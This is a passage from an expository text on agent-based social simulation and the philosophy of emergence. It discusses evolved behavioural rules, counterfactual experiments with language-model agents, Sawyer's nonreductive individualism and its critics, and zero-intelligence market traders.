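Epstein (2023), in *Inverse Generative Social Science*, proposes starting from the problem of many possible rules. Modellers normally write the agents' rules and see what pattern results. In the inverse approach, they choose the large-scale pattern and let a computer search for rules that produce it. The modeller supplies only the building blocks of a rule, such as "share of neighbours like me" or "distance from my present home", and the permitted ways of combining them. An evolutionary algorithm then assembles a population of rules, runs a model with each one, scores the results against the target pattern, and makes new rules by altering and combining the best. After many rounds, it may find a family of rules that produce the pattern.

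Epstein thinks having several successful rules is an advantage, and compares them to the rival models that forecasters use to plot a hurricane's possible paths. To choose between the rules, researchers need information about individuals from new data or experiments. He also notes that an agent-based model and a few equations for the whole population can produce the same curve of infections in an epidemic. Forecasting the number of cases may not require knowing which is right, but persuading people to accept a vaccine requires knowing how they decide.

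Segregation is one of the first test cases. Real cities often contain segregated and mixed districts side by side. In *Generating Mixed Patterns of Residential Segregation*, Gunaratne, Hatna and colleagues (2023) say that Schelling's kind of model cannot produce this pattern. They evolved new rules for choosing a home and found that strongly mixed patterns appeared when the rules included social factors besides racial bias.

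Other modellers had already produced such patterns with Schelling's own mechanism by letting people's tolerance vary. Mixed and segregated areas formed together when a large enough part of the population had a threshold below one-fifth or above two-thirds. A city with both kinds of district might therefore contain people who care about things other than their neighbours' race, or people who care about race to very different degrees. We can't tell which from a map of the city, but we might from a survey of its residents.

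### Changing one rule at a time

Xue and colleagues write that agent-based models often fail to convince people that their mechanisms are the real ones. They recommend counterfactual experiments, in which researchers change one thing in a simulated society and compare the result with what happened without the change. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (September 2026), Liu, Shang and colleagues propose a method called RePair that applies this idea to language-model agents.

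The researcher builds a simulated world and checks that it works, that the agents can do what the theory requires, and that the outcome has room to rise or fall. In one world, 32 households on a mid-century American street decide every half-year whether to move. The researcher then writes a possible mechanism as a sentence, such as "Your family expects that neighbors like you will leave before long", and records in advance which way it should change the outcome. The researcher runs the world twice with the same model, descriptions and starting state, including the sentence in only one run. The researcher repeats the comparison with different models and wordings, then reads what the agents did.

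The outcome measured in the street was the difference between the rates at which white and Black households left. With no added sentence, the difference was 2.4 percentage points per half-year. Telling every family that it would rather not live where most neighbours were not its own kind raised it by 3.6 points, to 6.0. Telling them instead that they would rather not live beside families unlike themselves raised it by 4.3 points, but this effect varied more between runs.

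The agents' actions sometimes contradicted the explanation for a rule's effect. In another world, sixteen agents put credits into a shared project and then moved to new groups, so that generosity could spread between groups. An instruction to copy those around them raised contributions by 1.76 credits. But contributions were already higher in the first period, before any agent had seen what others gave, so copying cannot explain the early increase. Looking at the first period is the same check as letting the cars drive through one another. It doesn't rule out later copying, which Liu and colleagues say would need a separate experiment to test.

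In a third simulated world, agents could pay to punish one another for giving too little. When told that they were willing to spend money to make a point, they punished about 16 more times per run, but the share of decisions in which they contributed anything fell by 2.7 percentage points. The agents followed the rule, but it didn't produce the result expected from experiments with people, in which punishment keeps contributions up.

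These experiments identify the effect of a sentence on a simulated group, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that people would react the same way. The results can also depend on the phrasing. Agents were told in 26 different ways that they disliked ending up with less than others, and half of those phrasings moved contributions in the opposite direction to the prediction.

Even so, the experiments are a fair test of how well researchers can predict outcomes from rules. Across four worlds, Liu and colleagues predicted the effects of 23 rules, many taken from published theories about people, and only 12 had a clear effect in the predicted direction. Some of the misses may be due to differences between language models and people, but knowing the sentence that every agent had received was often not enough to predict what the group would do.

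Reasoning from outcomes to rules was also unreliable. Wanting similar neighbours widened the gap between white and Black departures by 2.4 points, and expecting similar neighbours to leave widened it by 2.1, so the gap alone is hardly enough to tell which rule the families had been given. The separate departure rates distinguish the rules better, because wanting similar neighbours made mainly white families leave, while expecting them to leave made both groups go, and go sooner.

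## Can social properties be irreducible if only individuals exist?

In Liu and colleagues' simulation of a street, families who wanted similar neighbours and families who expected such neighbours to leave produced nearly the same gap between white and Black departures. Philosophers call this multiple realisability: many lower-level arrangements can produce the same higher-level property. The sociologist R. Keith Sawyer, who divided emergentists into individualists and collectivists, uses it to defend a position between the two. According to his nonreductive individualism, only individuals exist, yet some laws about societies do not reduce to laws about individuals.

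### A law about churches

Sawyer took the pattern of his argument from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked in 1974 why sciences such as psychology and economics do not reduce to physics. People pay one another with shell beads, banknotes or signed cheques. An economist can state laws about payments in general, but a physicist would need a list of objects with nothing physical in common, and a generalisation about that list would not be a law of physics. Sawyer's version for societies has five steps:

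1. Only individuals exist. A society contains people and their relations, and no further substance.
2. Social properties supervene on individual ones. If two groups are alike in every fact about their members and the relations between them, they cannot differ in any social property.
3. Many unlike sets of individual facts can realise the same social property. Sawyer's example is "being a church". A cathedral congregation, a silent Quaker meeting and a few families who pray in secret could all qualify.
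4. These sets may have nothing in common that anyone can describe in terms of individuals, except by listing them: "these beliefs and actions, or those, or those". Such a list is "wildly disjunctive", and a law about such a jumble is no useful law.
5. A law about churches can therefore hold without any matching law about individuals. That social law does not reduce.

On this view, each particular church is just particular people doing particular things. But Sawyer denies that the type "church" matches any type of individual fact, as Cresswell (2021) explains in *Sawyer's Theory of Social Causation*.

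Multiple realisability alone does not block a reduction. The 60 cars on the ring road can be arranged in a vast number of ways, but a single subtraction covers them all. The argument for irreducibility also needs the individual-level states that can realise a social property to be wildly disjunctive, meaning that they have no meaningful individual-level description in common. Sawyer thinks this is probable but accepts that only empirical research can show whether it is true.

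To measure a pattern in an agent-based model, a modeller needs a procedure that recognises it from the agents' states. Joshua Epstein's procedure for a 3:2:1 split of wealth, for instance, was a list of six arrangements. Such lists may be very long, but because the modeller has a procedure, some rule always generates them. Nobody has a procedure that recognises churches from facts about individuals, so Sawyer's argument is stronger for real societies than for models.

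Even then, Sawyer's argument concerns laws, not single outcomes. If social properties supervene on individual ones, the facts about a town's people and their relations determine whether the town has a church. Sawyer's position is therefore much weaker than the classical emergentism that Joshua Epstein called incompatible with agent-based modelling.

### What is left for the social property to do?

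Sawyer also claims that social properties have effects. Suppose a group has the social property S today because of the individual facts I, and will have S* tomorrow because of the individual facts I*. In Sawyer's diagram, one arrow runs from S down to I*, representing downward causation. For example, the existence of a church may lead its members to baptise their children.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim had already objected to the same claim about minds and brains. Applied here, his objection is that if I is enough to bring about I*, S adds nothing. S could be a cause only if I* had two complete causes at once, as when two stones break a window at the same instant. Christian List, in *Causation and causal explanation*, calls objections of this kind exclusion arguments.

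Kim also answered Fodor, using the example of jade, which can be either of two minerals, jadeite or nephrite. A geologist who tests only jadeite learns little about nephrite, so the samples do not support a law about all jade. The same problem arises for churches. If churches share some feature at the level of individuals, that feature can explain a law about churches, and the law reduces after all. If they don't, a pattern observed in some churches gives no reason to expect it in the others.

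The sociologist Jens Greve pressed Kim's case against Sawyer in 2012. Sawyer's *Response to "Emergence in Sociology"* (2012) maintains that his original paper had already answered Kim by drawing on other philosophers of mind to argue that wild disjunction itself supports downward causation. Sawyer adds that Greve failed to show that the social level differs from the mental one in this respect, and cites improvised theatre and social networks as examples of irreducible group properties. His reply does not resolve the jade dilemma, because the wilder the disjunction, the less reason there is to expect one law to hold across it.

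List and Peter Menzies offer a better defence, which treats a cause as whatever makes the difference to an effect. The philosopher Stephen Yablo gave the example of a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's exact shade was enough to make the pigeon peck, but crimson would have worked too, so the difference-maker was that the triangle was red. Similarly, the difference-maker for the jam on the ring road is the number of cars rather than their exact starting positions. Rearranging the 60 cars still leaves at least 20 waiting, but removing 20 cars lets the jam dissolve.

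In *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, List and Spiekermann (2013) use similar ideas to reconcile individualism and holism. They accept that political phenomena result from individual attitudes and behaviour, but argue that researchers need a social-level explanation when a social regularity is robust to changes in the individuals who realise it. Otherwise, researchers can explain the regularity through individuals.

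The jam on the ring road passes this test, but Granovetter's riot does not. An explanation in terms of "a crowd with an average threshold of about 50" leaves out the important fact that replacing one person can stop the riot. Music Lab had outcomes of both kinds. Success was unequal in every world, but a particular song's share varied greatly between worlds.

Julie Zahle, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes two claims that holists make. The first is that social scientists cannot do without explanations in terms of social phenomena, and the second is that such explanations do not always need an account of what the individuals are doing. List and Spiekermann's test supports the first claim well but the second less well, at least on the ring road, where the subtraction works only because each driver needs an empty space to move into.

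### Powers that come from relations

The sociologist Dave Elder-Vass defends social causes without relying on wild lists. In his 2010 book *The Causal Power of Social Structures*, he argues that a group has causal powers because of the way its members are related, and that the members would lack these powers without that organisation. One of his main examples is the "norm circle", the people who are committed to endorsing and enforcing a norm. Someone who glares at a queue-jumper acts alone but has the backing of everybody else who would have glared, so the queue-jumper is responding to the circle as well as to the person glaring.

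Elder-Vass allows that we can explain how such a power works by describing the members and their relations, but he denies that this explains the power away. The philosopher Tobias Hansson Wahlberg objected that the group is then causally redundant, since the related members produce all the effects. This is the same objection as Kim's exclusion argument.

Much of this dispute is about what counts as a fact about individuals. If such facts cover only what each person is like alone, the norm circle has a power that its members lack. Facts about individuals fully account for that power if they also include who is present and how people respond to one another. The jam on the ring road also depends on relations between the drivers, and anyone who knows those relations can deduce it. A power of this kind therefore does not prevent prediction.

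### Actors and schoolteachers

Sawyer insists that evidence should settle these questions, and Cresswell holds him to that standard. Sawyer's best evidence comes from his own studies of improvised theatre. Each actor's turn adds to the scene and limits what the others can plausibly do next, so a coherent scene emerges that nobody planned.

Sawyer says that social causes of this kind do not depend on people's intentions or awareness. He draws an analogy with neurons, which are unaware of the mind they belong to. Cresswell replies that improvising actors are not like neurons. Sawyer identified eight improvisation games, each with its own rules, which the actors had to learn. One rule was not to write the script in your head. The actors did not plan the finished scene, but they produced it by intentionally following rules they understood.

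The jumble was also not very wild, since Sawyer reported regularities that explained many of the patterns in the dialogues. Cresswell concludes that the theatre studies support the idea that a scene constrains its actors, but that wild disjunction plays no part in these studies and sociologists should probably drop it.

Margaret Archer reached a similar verdict from a much larger case, her 800-page history of state education in England, Denmark, France and Russia between 1789 and 1975. She found regularities, such as a long tension between forces that standardised schooling and forces that diversified it, and called Sawyer's concept "wildly inappropriate" to her material. But her history is mainly about the state, political parties and the teachers' union, not individual teachers. Regularities among groups do not show that the underlying facts about individuals are orderly. Cresswell concedes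 that a complete account of the four school systems in terms of individuals would undoubtedly be varied enough to count as a wild disjunction, and far longer than 800 pages.

Archer and Sawyer also disagree about whether a social property's past affects what it causes now. Sawyer holds that it does not, because a social property depends only on individual facts at the same moment. Archer objects that English teachers could influence policy in the 1960s because of the bargaining power they had built up over decades, and Cresswell finds her argument stronger.

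Agent-based models give some support to both views. A program calculates the next state from the present one, as Sawyer's picture requires, but the present state includes the effects of past ones. In the naming game, an agent's memories of earlier meetings affect its next choice. Someone who knew every agent's memories could forecast the next round without knowing how those memories arose, but would need the history to explain why the agents have them.

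### Houses, ovens and absent parents

The arguments so far rest on the assumption that the parts of a society are people, which Brian Epstein (2011) challenges in *Agent-Based Modeling and the Fallacies of Individualism*. He distinguishes what causes a fact from what the fact consists in. A hot pot heats the water in it, but the water's temperature depends on the water's molecules. He thinks modellers misjudge what social facts consist in, and so leave out things that matter.

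The "locality fallacy" is the mistake of assuming that a fact about a group depends only on the group's members and their immediate surroundings. Suppose a university's first-year class has four students, aged 17, 18, 19 and 20, so their average age is 18½. They spend a day in a lecture hall and hardly change, but events elsewhere change the average age of the class. At 10 am the parents of the two youngest withdraw them from the university, which raises the average to 19½. At 11 am the 20-year-old's parents withdraw their child too, which lowers it to 19. At 1 pm the 17-year-old's parents reverse their decision, and it falls to 18. At 3 pm the trustees dissolve the university, and the class no longer has an average age.

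Measures of segregation can behave in the same way. Suppose a city has four streets of equal population in a row, and their residents are, in order, all black, all white, all black and all white. If the city treats each street as a district, the index of dissimilarity is 1, the highest possible value. If it merges the first two streets into one district and the last two into another, the index is 0. Nobody has moved, so even a perfect model of where people live could not predict the index without the district boundaries.

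Epstein also rejects the "levels fallacy", the idea that social things break down into individual people. A bakery has bakers, but it also has ovens, flour and cash registers. His most troublesome example is the insurance company AIG, which had promised to cover losses on mortgage-backed bonds. Its obligations could change because owners let the mortgaged houses decay, because depositors panicked and brought down banks, or because AIG's board chose to default. Each cause involves different objects, so the manageable set of parts a modeller picks at the start may later fail to determine the fact of interest.

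He proposes adding the large-scale property to the model as an element with causes and effects of its own. The modeller would then give up on building everything from the bottom up and would risk counting some causes twice, once as houses and once as obligations. Epstein suspects that many modellers already include large-scale facts without saying so, for example when they adjust a traffic model's settings until it produces the right jams.

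The criticism is fair for models of firms and finance, but much weaker for models of traffic jams, riots and neighbourhoods. Epstein exempts facts such as the density of traffic at an intersection, which depend only on what is at the intersection. He also does not think that agent-based models have to be individualist. Artificial Anasazi, for example, included soil and drought as well as households.

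Whether a model with such parts still counts as individualist depends partly on how individualism is defined. Marchionni and Ylikoski think it is confusing to tie agent-based simulation to methodological individualism, because many people take that doctrine to be reductionist. Di Iorio and Chen, in *On the Connection Between Agent-Based Simulation and Methodological Individualism*, criticise this view and defend a nonreductionist individualism that fits agent-based simulation.

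### Traders who pick prices at random

An institution's rules may be another part of a social system that is not a person. In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested how much such rules can achieve when traders do almost no reasoning. They simulated a double auction, a market in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out asking prices, and a deal takes place when a bid meets an ask. Their "zero-intelligence" traders chose prices at random and did not learn, remember or try to make a profit.

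Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the traders' total gain as a percentage of the largest possible gain. In five markets, computer traders that made random offers and could trade at a loss achieved between 48.8% and 90%. When the program barred them from bidding more than a good was worth to them or selling for less than it cost them, they achieved between 97.1% and 99.9%. Human traders in the same markets achieved between 90.2% and 100%.

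A market with four people shows how the ban works. A unit of a good is worth 100 to Ann and 60 to Bob. Carl can supply a unit at a cost of 20, and Dora at a cost of 80. The price only moves money from buyer to seller, so the gain from a deal is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost. The total gain is highest, at 80, when Ann buys from Carl and the other two don't trade. If people can trade at a loss and keep trading at random for long enough, both buyers end up with a unit. The total gain is then (100 + 60) − (20 + 80) = 60, or 75% of the maximum, regardless of who bought from whom.

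Now suppose the market forbids losses. The program repeatedly picks a buyer and a seller at random. The buyer bids a random amount between 0 and the good's value to that buyer, and the seller asks a random amount between the cost and 100. Ann and Carl make a deal in 40% of their meetings, Bob and Carl in 17%, Ann and Dora in 10%, and Bob and Dora never. The first deal is therefore between Ann and Carl 60% of the time, which gives the best outcome. Otherwise, the remaining pair eventually trades too, and the total gain is 60. The average efficiency is 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 75% = 90%. The ban raises average efficiency by 15 points, even though the traders still choose their prices at random.

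Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, not from the traders' motives or intelligence. In 2007 Steven Gjerstad and Jason Shachat objected that the simulation's ban on losses is not part of a double auction. Sensible people avoid losses on their own, they argued, so the simulation still included some of the individual rationality it was supposed to remove. This is a strong objection to the claim that reasoning hardly matters. The simulated outcome would be the same whether the ban was a market rule or a habit of the traders, so we cannot tell from the outcome which it is.

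Random traders are also poor predictors of prices. In 1997 Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed that their average price can be far from the equilibrium price, at which the number of buyers equals the number of sellers. In the four-person market, any price between 60 and 80 is an equilibrium, because only Ann would buy and only Carl would sell. If Ann and Carl trade halfway between a random bid and a random ask, only three-eighths of their deals fall in that range. We can predict roughly how much traders will gain from the institution and one simple restriction on their behavior, but we can't predict what they will pay.

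### When agents notice the pattern

The auction's rules affect every trader, but the traders do not need to know what the whole market is doing. Sawyer has complained that standard agent-based models leave out downward causation, because the agents react only to one another and only the researcher sees the group pattern. A modeller can write the traffic program without mentioning jams. Each car's next position follows from the present positions, so the premise of Kim's exclusion argument holds by construction.

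Daniel Little's *Downward causation* (2018) describes the sceptical view that all apparent downward causation is only the sum of individuals' actions. Little rejects this view. He believes that individuals generate all social phenomena, but also that structures, ideologies and institutions have real effects on the people who live among them. In *Downward Causation*, Hodgson also looks for a moderate version, which he calls "reconstitutive". In this version, institutions can reshape people's habits and preferences, but social forces cannot overturn the principles that govern human minds and bodies. He and the economist Thorbjørn Knudsen illustrated the idea in 2004 with simulated drivers who choose between left and right. As a convention spreads, driving on that side becomes a habit, which then affects later choices.

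People can also notice a social pattern and react to it. The sociologist Nigel Gilbert called the results second-order emergence. For example, residents may decide that a district is "rough", and those who can afford to leave do so because of the label. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rosaria Conte, who studied cognition and social simulation, argued that modellers therefore need agents that can mentally represent social patterns. Castelfranchi called this cognitive emergence. Conte and her colleagues used the word "immergence" for the way a norm enters people's minds, and built agents that could come to treat a common practice as an obligation.

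Some simpler models already contain this kind of feedback. Granovetter's rioters react to the size of the riot, and visitors to Music Lab reacted to the download counts. Sawyer's complaint is therefore too sweeping. However, the rioters and visitors respond to a number that someone else defined, whereas Gilbert's residents also have to invent the category.

Such agents act on their beliefs about the group, which can be wrong. In Granovetter's second crowd, which has nobody with a threshold of 1, the riot stops after one person breaks a window. Suppose the people in the square rely on a radio reporter who always counts one rioter too many. The reporter announces two rioters, so the two people with a threshold of 2 join in. The reporter then announces four, so the people with thresholds of 3 and 4 join, and so on until all 100 are rioting. The false report has the same effect as a real second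 rioter would have had. This fits badly with Sawyer's claim that social causes need not pass through anyone's awareness, because the size of the riot matters in this crowd only through what people believe it to be.

Feedback from the group does not always make a society harder to predict, because when everyone responds to the same total, a forecaster may need to follow only that total. Granovetter's rule and De Marzo and colleagues' formula for language-model agents are examples. But Buss, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's population of machines also responds to a head count, and under some global rules there seems to be no better way to predict it far ahead than to simulate it.
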